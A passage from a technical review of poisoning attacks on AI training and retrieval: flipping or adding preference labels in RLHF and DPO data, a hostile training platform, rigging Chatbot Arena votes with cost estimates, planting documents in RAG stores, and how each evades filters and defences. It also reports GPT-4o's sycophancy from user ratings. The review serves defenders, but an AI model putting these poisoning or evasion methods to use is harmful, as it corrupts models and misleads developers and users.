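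The worked example behaves the same way. When the gap between the two scores is zero, each of the 700 honest labels pushes the gap up with a force of ½ and each of the other 300 pushes it down with a force of ½, for a net upward push of 200. Flipping one of the 700 replaces an upward ½ with a downward ½, which reduces the net push by 1. So 200 flips cancel the push, and the 201st reverses the preference.

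The paper turns this into a minimum number of flips:

flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

Here g is the push that the clean data would exert on the model the attacker wants, and ‖g‖ is its size. β is a DPO setting that scales how strongly each preference counts. Each flip changes the push by at most 2β, which gives the bound. Because g is a sum over honest pairs, doubling the honest pairs on a subject doubles the minimum number of flips for that subject. Adding honest pairs on other subjects does little to protect it.

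A minimum of this kind is useful to a defender because an attacker who can flip fewer labels must fail. However, it holds only for the simplified model, and the number of flips actually needed may be much higher. For some goals, no combination of flips works.

Nika and colleagues (2025) studied the other route, adding pairs. By the account in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, they found that an attacker must add many pairs, in numbers that grow in proportion to the original dataset. The worked example gives a sense of the difference:

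| Result the attacker wants on the feature | Labels to flip | Pairs to add |
|---|---|---|
| Gap reduced from 0.85 to 0.41 | 100 | 167 |
| Preference reversed | 201 | 401 |
| Opposite preference, as strong as the honest one (30% to 70%) | 400 | about 1,330 |
| Opposite preference at 5% to 95% | 650 | 13,000 |

Reversing the preference takes twice as many added pairs as flipped labels, because each flip also removes an honest label. The difference widens for stronger effects because an added pair shifts the model less and less once the model already agrees with it. In the last row, the attacker has to flip 0.65% of the labels or add pairs equal to 13% of the dataset.

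By this arithmetic, adding 1% false pairs should not have worked as well as it did in *Best-of-Venom*. It probably did because the honest pairs hardly covered the subject. Few raters can have compared an answer that praises Coca Cola for no reason with one that doesn't. If 20 honest pairs bear on that choice, 2,000 added pairs outnumber them a hundred to one. An attacker therefore needs to add few pairs on a subject the dataset neglects and many on one it covers well, while flipping labels requires existing pairs on the subject.

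The attacker must also be able to choose which labels to flip. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models built on Llama 3.2 and about 102,000 safety-related pairs. Flipping the 0.5% of labels that contributed most to safety, around 510 pairs, cut the smaller model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score on ordinary chat stayed at about 89. Flipping a random 0.5% did not reduce safety. Choosing the labels required the whole dataset and a reward model already trained on it.

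Hired raters can't choose which pairs they label if the operator assigns them at random. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 people labelled the public safety dataset, so four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. Suppose 70 raters share the 100,000 pairs in the worked example. Each gets about 14 pairs in which the responses differ on the feature, and would honestly have favoured the feature in about ten of them. A dishonest rater can therefore flip about ten useful labels, so the attacker needs about 20 of the 70 raters to reach 201 flips. Four raters would only cut the gap from 0.85 to 0.66.

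Anyone who can edit the dataset file can easily reach the same 0.2%, and so can a contributor who decides what to submit. Users of a chat product also choose their own prompts, so their ratings pose a different problem from hired labelling.

### A training platform that alters the customer's labels

Many developers use outside tools to run RLHF. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers what happens if an attacker builds one of these tools or tampers with a copy of an open-source library. One such library, TRL, had more than 8 million downloads.

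In this scenario, a customer uploads preference pairs to make a model less hateful. A classifier inside the platform looks for pairs on the attacker's subject. If it finds any, the platform reverses the preference labels on some or all of them before it trains the reward model. Otherwise training proceeds normally, so a trial run on another subject would not reveal the attack.

They tested this on 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which the classifier flagged as containing hate speech. Flipping the labels on all the flagged pairs lowered a small reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1%. Flipping a quarter of them, about 6% of the dataset, lowered it to 63.7%. They then used the poisoned reward models to train versions of GPT-2. A clean reward model's scores for the resulting answers shifted even with the smallest share of labels flipped.

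The experiment used large doses of false preference data on very small models, all under a billion parameters, and no people judged the answers. It gives little evidence of how many labels an attacker needs, but is a useful reminder that the customer has no clean model to compare with, and so never sees the 65.7%. Checking the file before upload doesn't help, because the platform makes its changes afterwards. A customer can keep some labelled pairs back, run the finished reward model on them outside the platform, and look at the results for each subject. Training a small reward model elsewhere on the same data would give the customer something to compare with. For an open-source library, the customer can also compare the installed code with the official release.

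A hostile platform could just as well alter the model's weights directly, in ways that checks on labels would miss.

### Filtering out labels that look wrong

A common way to filter preference data is to train a reward model, discard the pairs with the highest loss and retrain. Wang and colleagues tried this against their own attack, discarding the top 5% of pairs. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, so the filter caught some of the planted labels. But harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because the filter also discarded honest labels that the safety training needed.

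The loss formula may explain why so much got through. A flipped label stands out when the two answers have very different scores, as in the earlier example of 3 and 1. If the scores differ by only 0.1, a flip raises the loss only from 0.64 to 0.74. RankPoison tends to select pairs with close scores. Wang and colleagues chose them to preserve the model's safety, not to avoid the filter, but an attacker trying to avoid it would make the same choice.

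The filter can also remove honest labels before planted ones, because the planted ones may have the lower loss. If an attacker flips 400 labels in the worked example, the split becomes 300 to 700. The 300 remaining honest labels in favour of the feature then have a loss of 1.20 each, against 0.36 for the planted ones.

Wu and colleagues tested the loss filter and two other defences on the language-model attack with 0.3% of labels flipped. One looks for pairs with unusual internal representations. The other, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels to limit the influence of any single one, then corrects for the noise statistically. None of the three had a significant effect. ALIBI did best on the Amazon data, where it cut the success of an attack with 10% of labels flipped from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. The attacks were not designed to evade these defences, so an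 attacker who planned for them would probably do better.

### Agreement between raters

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the labeling over many raters, collecting several labels for each pair and using the majority label. They did not test this, and simple arithmetic suggests that voting helps only on some subjects.

Suppose 4 of 70 raters always vote against the feature, and the operator assigns three raters at random to each pair. Where 95% of honest raters favor the feature, the dishonest raters lower the share of labels favoring it from 95% to 90% if each pair gets a single label. With a majority vote of three, the share falls from 99% to 97%, less than half the drop. Where only 70% of honest raters favor the feature, the share falls from 70% to 66% with a single label and from 78% to 73% with a majority of three. The drop is slightly larger with the majority vote because, when one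 of the three raters is dishonest, the two honest raters often disagree and the dishonest one decides.

Comparing raters with one another is more promising if the operator does it by subject. In the worked example with 70 raters, each labels about 1,430 pairs. A rater who always votes against the feature casts about ten more unusual votes than an honest one, which raises the rater's overall disagreement rate by 0.7 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. But on the 14 pairs that concern the feature, that rater votes against it every time, while an honest rater would do so about four times. The chance that an honest rater would vote against it on all 14 pairs is roughly one in 20 million.

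An attacker who knew about the check could vote against the feature in only eight of the 14 pairs. That would look like ordinary variation, but reversing the preference would then take more than 50 of the 70 raters. The check also works only if the operator has sorted the pairs by the right subject. A rater with an odd pattern may sincerely hold an unusual view. Wu and colleagues stress that preferences have no correct answer to check against, so even careful reading of individual labels can't reliably tell malicious labels from sincere ones.

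### Trusted comparisons, subject by subject

An operator can test each reward model against a separate set of comparisons labeled by vetted people. The results have to be broken down by subject, because an overall score can miss an attack. In *Best-of-Venom*, the poisoned reward models scored the same as clean ones on ordinary pairs (71.8% on HH-RLHF). When the attacker's answer was paired with the one raters had preferred, the poisoned models chose the attacker's answer 88% of the time, compared with 22% for a clean model, so a test on that subject would have caught the attack. *SAFER* reports the same pattern, with a drop of nine points on safety and almost none on chat.

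Accuracy can miss a shift even within a single subject. After 100 flips in the worked example, the gap has halved, but the answer with the feature still scores higher in every pair, so accuracy doesn't change. Operators should instead compare the gap with the one that the trusted labels imply. With 200 trusted pairs on the subject, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.41 stands out, but a fall to 0.75 does not.

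None of these experiments tested an attacker who knew about the trusted set. Such an attacker would pick a subject the set leaves out, so it makes sense to keep the list of subjects private and change it from time to time. The trusted set also needs protection, because someone who can write to it can hide the rest of the attack.

### Tracing a score back, and comparing several reward models

Influence estimates approximate how much a reward model's score would change if a particular label were different. One of the attacks that Wu and colleagues built uses this calculation to decide which labels to flip. An auditor could use the same mathematics to look for the labels responsible when a reward model gives a strange answer a high score.

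The exact calculation takes a lot of computing because it involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter in the model. An approximate version performed poorly and took about 12 hours for one attack on a model that plays Atari games, and Wu and colleagues left this family of methods out of their language-model tests. In those tests they ranked pairs by how closely their answers resembled the target, which was enough for the 0.3% result. An auditor can run the same search with little computing by listing the pairs closest to the suspicious answer and looking for near-identical comparisons with opposite labels. But an attacker who flipped all the similar pairs would leave no contradiction to find, and both methods need a suspicious answer to start from.

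An operator can also use a committee of reward models to find false labels, by dividing the data into parts, training a model on each, and setting aside pairs whose label most of the models dispute. Whether this works depends on how the operator divides the data. If the operator splits the worked example at random into five parts, each gets about 40 of the 201 flipped labels. All five models then learn roughly the same shifted preference, so their agreement isn't evidence that the labels are correct. If the operator splits the data by contributor instead, and one contributor supplied all the false labels, only one model is affected and the other four outvote it.

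Baumgärtner and colleagues come closest to testing a defense in *Best-of-Venom*, where they used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned language model's answers. The clean model picked few answers that named the attacker's subject until most of the candidates did, leaving few alternatives. They suggest using different sources for the reward model's data and the fine-tuning examples. The attacker in their experiment hadn't prepared for a second reward model. One who had could contribute to several sources, though that would take more accounts and time.

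### Looking inside the reward model

*SAFER* more directly examines what the reward model responds to. Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity using a large dictionary of features, here 16,384, with only a few active at once, here 64. They picked the features that differed most between winning and losing answers, had GPT-4o rate how closely each related to safety, and kept 32. They then scored each preference pair by how much more strongly the winner showed safe features than the loser.

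Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs from the original data raised the safety result from 92.3 to 94.2 for the reward model with 1 billion parameters, and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the one with 3 billion. That is one to two points better than removing 4% at random. So the method found some labels that were hurting the model even though nobody had planted them.

The poisoning and cleaning experiments were separate, but the formula predicts how cleaning would treat planted labels. Swapping a pair's winner and loser reverses the sign of its score. The attack in *SAFER* flips the highest-scoring pairs, so they would then score lowest and the cleaning step would remove them first, assuming the false labels have not distorted the features themselves. An attacker who knew about the method would flip pairs with middling scores, and would need more of them for the same effect. The 32 features also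 cover only safety, so labels planted to promote a brand would probably get past the cleaning step.

### From small open models to current systems

All these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, released by 2024. Commercial systems in 2026 are far larger, and the evidence on whether larger models are more resistant is mixed. In *PoisonBench*, mentions of the chosen subject rose by 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and by 78 in the largest one tested. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. Extrapolating either trend to a model many times larger would be a guess.

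The experiments also used one dataset and one preference signal. A commercial developer may combine several signals, as OpenAI does, so a false label counts for less. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the entire preference dataset, which is unrealistic for private data. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who saw only part of the data and found that success fell slowly as they saw less of it, but only in simulated control tasks and Atari games. However, reinforcement learning tended to strengthen the attack in *Best-of-Venom*, where the share of answers naming the subject usually grew with each round.

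The balance between honest and false labels is more likely to carry over to other models than the percentages are, because it depends much more on the data than on the model. A frontier developer with millions of comparisons may still have only a few hundred about a minor drug or a local election, and an attacker who can choose labels needs to outweigh only those.

Operators can measure how much false preference data it takes to shift their own reward models by planting known false labels in a private copy of the data, in several amounts and on several subjects, and training a reward model on it. The test shows how far the scores move and which planted labels the existing checks catch. It should include labels chosen by someone who knows how those checks work, since almost no published defence has been tested against them.

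## Public ratings, votes and self-interested raters

Anyone with an account can rate answers in a chat product, vote on a comparison site or upvote a forum post. Unlike hired raters, these users also choose the subject, so false labels only have to outweigh the honest ones on that subject. A developer deciding whether to train on such a signal needs to know how much one determined user can influence the result and how well honest users' ratings measure quality.

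### What one user can plant by rating answers

Hillel and colleagues tested the chat-product case on open models with 7 billion parameters. The user can't write the model's answer, so the attack needs a prompt that makes the model give the planted answer about half the time and an honest answer otherwise. If the model never gave the planted answer, the user would have nothing to reward, and if it always did, a thumbs-up would teach it little. GPT-5, which they tested only at this step, gave the planted answer 43% of the time, so this step also works on a stronger model.

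Researchers simulated a user who upvoted planted answers and downvoted honest ones. They mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset and retrained the model with KTO.

| Planted content | Model picks it when offered two options | Model gives it when asked an open question |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 65%, up from 5% | No, even with 2,000 planted ratings out of 5,000 |
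| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No, even with 2,000 planted ratings out of 5,000 |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% of programs |

People rarely give a chatbot two options to choose between, so the last column matters more. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen something a model already does sometimes more easily than it can replace what the model knows. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, planted content appeared in only 16% of open answers. When the researchers wrote 200 training examples themselves, it appeared in 93%. Letting users rate only what the model writes therefore protects against false facts, but much less against bad behavior the model already shows sometimes.

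The effect shrank to about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones when the training method was DPO. Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed in any of the experiments, so a routine capability check would not have caught the attack.

Adding ordinary ratings did little to dilute the planted ones. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. This fits the label-flipping arithmetic, because the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects and so did not counteract the planted ones. Nobody in the experiment gave a thumbs-up to honest answers on the planted subject, which is realistic for an invented animal but less so for the stock market.

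Random sampling would give a provider some protection. If the provider trains on one rating in a hundred, an attacker has to submit 10,000 planted ratings to get about 100 into the training data. At 50 ratings per account, that takes 200 accounts, which cost about $60 at 30 cents each. The harder part would be submitting 10,000 ratings on one subject without anyone noticing.

### Rigging a public comparison site

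Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows a visitor two answers from unnamed models and reveals the names after the visitor votes. It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. A high rank is good advertising, so developers have a motive to cheat, but anyone trying to cheat first has to work out which model wrote which answer.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and four universities identified which model wrote an anonymous answer with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tried. They collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. Asking a model for its name also worked, but Arena discards votes where an answer reveals the name. A developer promoting its own model can identify it more easily, by checking the answers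 against records of what the model wrote.

The researchers then added simulated dishonest votes to Arena's real voting history. Their cost formula is:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · a + N · b + d

N is the number of actions the attacker takes, m is the number allowed per account, a is the price of an account, b is the cost of each action and d is the cost of the classifier. With no defences, one account is enough and the attack costs about $440 in total, nearly all of it for the classifier. The attacker spends most of their effort waiting for the target model, which appeared in about one comparison in 65.

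The dollar figures below come from applying this formula to the simulated attacks, without the $440. They are based on either a limit of 100 comparisons per account, at 30 cents an account, or a rule that every prompt must be new. The researchers estimate that a new prompt with its own classifier costs about $2.20.

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Comparisons opened | Cost of accounts | Cost of new prompts |
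|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | $135 | $99,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $618 | $453,200 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $72 | $52,800 |

Limiting activity per account barely hinders an attacker. Requiring new prompts creates more work, but Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* how an attacker could avoid most of it. They trained a single classifier to recognize 25 models across many prompts, which took a few hours on two GPUs. It named the right model 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen. Accuracy would probably be lower on Arena itself, which lists many more models.

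Min and colleagues also found that an attacker can help the target model by voting in comparisons where it doesn't appear. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote against the model ranked just above the target helps the target. In an idealized simulation, 20,000 dishonest votes of this kind raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the target. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places, compared with about two.

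### Which defences raised the cost

One defence compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users. When the target model isn't in a comparison, this catches attackers who vote at random but not those who vote according to the public ranking. Arena could publish a slightly altered ranking so that anyone copying it would stand out. The Google-led study found that this improves detection, but it also gives honest readers a less accurate ranking.

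Min and colleagues tested three defences, including suspending users who abstain or declare ties many times in a row. This cut the gain from one simple strategy by 80%, but an attacker can avoid suspension by voting at random. Another defence, comparing users with ordinary voters, worked against the researchers' strongest attack until the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally. Detection then fell to 20%, and the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain.

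Discarding votes in which a strong favourite lost did not stop the manipulation. The target still rose six or seven places even when the filter removed every loss by a model expected to win more than 70% of the time. The filter also distorts honest results, since a model that honest voters prefer 75% of the time would appear to win every comparison.

When the Google-led study came out, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. At the time, it knew of no attempts to rig its ranking. It is unclear whether these measures have stopped anyone since. Arena's public rules cover how it lists and samples models but not how it checks voters. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like.

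Later public changes mostly concern developers. In 2025, LMArena promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to state clearly that any developer may test several variants of a model before release, and to mark retired models more clearly. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, include both changes. They also let Arena show new and leading models more often and list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, so an attacker would wait less for a new model to appear and have fewer honest votes to outweigh.

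### Do public votes end up in training?

Arena's own documents show that it shares data with developers to help them improve their models. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site in its early years, offered early data access to developers "who wish to improve their models." Arena still shares conversation data for this purpose with developers who test unreleased models. These documents do not establish that any developer has trained a reward model on the votes.

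Developers have a reason to train on Arena data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons and estimated that four companies had received 62.8% of the data. It also estimated that fine-tuning on Arena data could improve a model's result on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, by 112% in relative terms, though that gain could come from the prompts alone.

In published research, the votes have influenced reward models indirectly. *CHARM* (2025) calibrates reward models against Arena scores, so a rigged ranking could affect a reward model even if it was not trained on individual votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) collected 12,190 Arena votes, but only to evaluate models that had already been trained. Sacra's investor profile, *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, reports second-hand that Arena trained a product called Max on more than 5 million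 votes. Max is not a reward model but a router, which chooses which model should answer a question.

Other companies reserve broader rights over feedback. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio lets the company use thumbs-up ratings and preference votes to improve its products and machine learning technologies. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a study in which six leading US companies fed user inputs back into their models, but this doesn't show how many of the six also train on ratings.

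### Forum upvotes as labels

Some preference datasets use votes that people cast for other purposes. The Reddit dataset SHP pairs two comments on the same post and treats the higher-scoring one as the better answer only if it was written later, because an earlier comment has had longer to collect votes.

An attacker on a forum can write the winning answer as well as vote for it, which a user rating a chatbot can't do. The attacker may also need only a few votes. If one comment has a score of 15 and a later one has 12, four upvotes on the later comment reverse the label. If the dataset's builder keeps only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, the attacker needs 18 upvotes, but that rule also discards many honest pairs, including most of the close ones. One promoted comment can affect several labels, because it may be paired with every earlier comment on the post.

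Even honest upvotes don't reliably measure accuracy, because people also upvote jokes and opinions they agree with. Training on upvotes is less risky for tone or interest than for medical or financial advice. Dataset builders should record when they collected the votes and check them again later, because the forum may have removed fake votes since then.

### When honest ratings mislead

User ratings misled OpenAI twice in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings and also tested it on a small number of users before release. It judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and those users liked the model. This result was falsely reassuring, because a test that relies on the same kind of rating as the training can't easily reveal that the rating is a poor guide.

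Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and launched the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. It now treats behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and it planned to add tests for flattery and a trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

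OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial, so testing ratings on their own is not enough. A developer who adds ratings to training should also train the same update without them, then compare the two versions on tests that don't use ratings. This would show what the ratings changed.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test training on votes more directly in *RSI Arena*. Ten AI agents each turned the same base model into a chat assistant, and the public voted on pairs of answers. Each agent then received the votes involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. With answer length and formatting adjusted for, eight of the ten models improved relative to a fixed reference model. Changes in benchmark scores were small and unrelated to these gains.

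In the first round, voters preferred the longer answer in 72% of decisive votes. The model that gained most had lengthened its median answer from 61 to 508 tokens (word fragments). Another model's score on a test of willingness to help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The experiment doesn't show that the votes caused this increase, and the lack of any mention of safety in the agents' instructions may have mattered as much.

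Huang and colleagues counted 1,291 of the 1,685 first-round votes, mainly excluding those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. They also inserted comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102. These checks catch careless voters, but someone rigging a vote would read the answers closely and pass.

### Raters who gain by misreporting

An attentive rater with a single account can still report false preferences to get a particular result. Suppose five raters each label all three pairs of answers A, B and C. Three rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, A second and C third. If the developer scores each answer by how many labels it wins, truthful labels give A 8, B 7 and C 0. But if the two raters who prefer B falsely mark C as better than A, A falls to 6 and B wins with 7.

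This scoring rule is the Borda count. Standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences this way, according to research cited in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025).

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings, and at least three outcomes can win, then either one voter always decides the result or some voter can, in some situation, gain by misreporting their preferences.

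The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common or that a voter will recognize one. Exploiting one usually requires some idea of how others will vote, which most people rating a chatbot don't have. The theorem doesn't apply when only two outcomes are possible, and voters then can't gain by misreporting their preferences in a simple majority vote. RLHF doesn't fall under this exception, even though each label compares only two answers, because training combines the labels to choose among a vast number of possible models.

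Restricting the preferences people can have also avoids the theorem. Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900 words, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. The average is 380 words, and if the developer uses it, the rater who wants 900 can get exactly that by claiming to want 3,500. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 300 words whatever number above 300 this rater reports. But if this rater opens four more accounts, the median becomes 900. A rule can make honesty the best policy for each account without stopping one person from running several, which is the problem the Sybil theorem covers.

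### What strategyproof training gives up

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are not strategyproof, and that one strategic rater can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad. That rater, who disagrees strongly with the others, gains more influence over the result by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

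They also show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters provides at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite result. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, and either can be very bad for everyone else. Raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

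Their alternative extends the median idea by fitting a separate reward model for each rater, taking the median of each parameter across those models, and training cautiously on the result. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as they supply more labels. This guarantee assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can adjust every feature independently. The second assumption is doubtful for text, where a longer answer usually also contains more detail and more mistakes.

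The method also needs a lot of data from each person. For d features, k raters and n labels from each rater, the error bound grows roughly as:

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

The first term falls as raters are added, but the second rises unless each rater also supplies more labels. The two terms are equal when n = k³, which means 1,000 labels each for ten raters and a million each for a hundred. The guarantee requires this many labels, but the method may work with fewer. The method suits a small panel of regular raters much better than a crowd of users who each rate a few answers.

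Other proposals have different drawbacks. Some pay raters so that honesty is profitable, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical. One gives more weight to the raters who prove most accurate over time, which requires raters to return regularly. Others assume that a limited share of the data is corrupted and train a model to tolerate it. The operator of an open rating button can't be sure how large that share is, because anyone can add accounts.

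### Choosing how to use open ratings

Each of the usual protections makes manipulation more laborious, and each loses some honest information.

| Choice | What it requires of an attacker | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Preparing accounts in advance, or buying old ones | Ratings from new users, who may have different needs |
| Limit on ratings per account | More accounts: 200 ratings at five each take 40 accounts, or about $12 | Some ratings from the most active honest users |
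| Less weight for accounts with no record | Building up a record of ordinary ratings | Slower response to new users, and more influence for regular ones |
| Weighting by agreement with trusted raters | Rating honestly most of the time | Pay for trusted raters, and less influence for people with sincere minority views |
| Keeping ratings out of training | Finding another way into the training data | A cheap signal covering subjects that paid raters may miss |

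As with hired raters, an account's overall agreement with trusted raters can hide lies about one subject. An account that rates 100 answers and lies about five of them barely changes its overall agreement, and forty such accounts could deliver 200 false ratings. Even an overall check adds work, because those accounts would also have to supply 3,800 honest ratings, but the operator should measure agreement separately for each subject.

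The limits work better when they also apply to each subject. An operator can cap the total weight that user ratings carry on any one subject, so that extra accounts stop helping an attacker once the ratings reach the cap. The cap also reduces real users' influence on subjects where many of them have noticed a genuine problem.

Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the safest use of open ratings is to choose which conversations vetted raters review. If answers about one drug get a burst of thumbs-down ratings, the operator can send those conversations to the vetted raters, who label them without seeing the original ratings. An attacker can still waste the reviewers' time or draw them away from other subjects, but can no longer supply the labels. The operator has to pay for the reviews and wait for them. For matters of taste, such as tone or formatting, training directly on limited and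 sampled ratings is easier to justify, provided the operator tests the result with something other than more ratings.

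## Planted documents in a retrieval corpus

A planted document can change answers as soon as the system has indexed it, whereas ratings and votes change a model only when a developer trains on them. The document affects only questions that lead the system to retrieve it. The risk is easiest to measure in a self-contained document store that outsiders or partners can add to, such as a help centre that takes in suppliers' manuals or a support desk that indexes customers' emails. There, the owner can copy the whole store and experiment on the copy.

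### Retrieval and adoption

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The system has to retrieve it for the question, and the language model has to give the document's claim as its answer.

Retrieval depends on a similarity score between the question Q and each document T:

S(Q, T) = Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(T) )

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and documents. Sim is usually the dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results, or cosine similarity, which does the same after scaling both lists to length one. Only the k highest-scoring documents reach the model, so a single planted document reaches it if it scores higher than the k-th best genuine one.

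Suppose a system retrieves the five highest-scoring documents for a question about refunds. If the fifth-best honest document on refunds scores 0.71, a planted document needs a higher score to be retrieved. If the corpus has only two documents on refunds, the fifth place might go to a page about shipping that scores 0.40, and a planted document that scores 0.41 would be retrieved. Thousands of documents on other subjects make little difference in either case. Similarly, honest labels on other subjects gave little protection in preference data.

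The retrieval score measures how close two texts are in subject and wording, not whether they are true, so a page with the wrong refund period can score as high as a page with the right one.

Zou and colleagues also tested planted texts that met only one of the conditions. The results below are for a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, with five planted texts per question.

| Planted text | Planted share of the texts the model read | Answers containing the false answer |
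|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but makes no claim | 100% | 3% |
| Made only to control the model's output | 0% | 2% |
| Makes the false claim, with no effort to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Makes the false claim and matches the question | 96% | 97% |

The third row matters most to an owner because an ordinary-looking false article may succeed without any technical work. A text that asserts something false about a subject already resembles questions on that subject. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, such texts filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time.

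### The reference result

Later papers start from the success rate of about 90% that Zou and colleagues reported with five planted texts per question. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, on three public question sets, with stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, success ranged from 88% to 99% across the models and stores. Access to the retriever's internal parameters made little difference.

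The attacker planted five texts, about two for every million in the smallest store. The system passed exactly five texts to the model, so the planted texts could fill every place, and they made up between 89% and 100% of what the model read. The model therefore rarely had to choose between true and false evidence, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens when the model also reads honest documents.

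The attacker in this experiment chooses the question in advance and knows its exact wording. The result is more worrying for private systems because the attacker doesn't need to see the document store or query the model. Users phrase the same question in many ways, but this may not protect them. Zou and colleagues tested rewording the questions as a defence and judged it insufficient.

### One document instead of five

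*DenialRAG* (2026) argues for assuming that an attacker controls fewer documents, since someone may be able to edit one public paragraph or change one entry in an internal knowledge base but not reliably control several coordinated documents. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) had already reported that attacks using a single planted document could work across six models on questions that involve several linked facts.

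Three papers reran the method of Zou and colleagues with one planted text per question and used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reran it to study how researchers measure an attack's success. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) and *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with their own new attacks. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

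| Experiment | Honest passages in the store | Planted texts per question | What counts as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7 million | 5 | Answer contains the false answer | 97% |
| Dahal and Xiong, same method | 2.7 million | 5 | Answer contains the false answer | 92% |
| Dahal and Xiong, same method | 2.7 million | 1 | Answer contains the false answer | 64% |
| Dahal and Xiong, same method | 2.7 million | 1 | Answer endorses the false answer | 42% |
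| Qian, same method | 361,000 | 1 | Answer endorses the false answer | 48% |
| Lu and colleagues, same method | 115 to 127 | 1 | Answer endorses it and did not before planting | 30–46% |
| Qian, new attack | 361,000 | 1 | Answer endorses the false answer | 57.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, new attack | 115 to 127 | 1 | Answer endorses it and did not before planting | 86–91% |

In the rows from Dahal and Xiong, the headline figure falls by 28 percentage points when one text is planted instead of five, and by another 22 when only endorsements of the false answer are counted. On HotpotQA with one planted text, 60 of 100 answers contained the false answer, but only 35 endorsed it. The others named it while hedging or rejecting it. With nothing planted, the false answer still appeared in 17 of the 100 cases, perhaps because some of these questions name two candidates and ask which is correct.

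When planted texts succeed, one is often enough. Dahal and Xiong planted five texts per question on Natural Questions, and 92 answers contained the false answer. In 91 of those cases, one of the texts could produce it alone. They also tried false answers that the model could reach only by combining a planted passage with an honest one, but this rarely worked. Of 311 attempts, seven met the strict test with an 8-billion-parameter model, and none did with a 70-billion-parameter one.

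The new attack by Lu and colleagues presents the false answer as a recent correction to the accepted one. Its high success rate comes with a serious caveat, because all 100 planted documents went into the same small store and made up almost half of it. They also made up 47% of what the system retrieved, about the share that random selection would have given. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions for which the store held 9,139 honest passages, the system retrieved a planted document for 66% of questions and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. If those successes all depended on planted text, the model adopted the false answer in more than nine out of ten cases where it read a planted document, so the attack's main obstacle was getting its documents retrieved.

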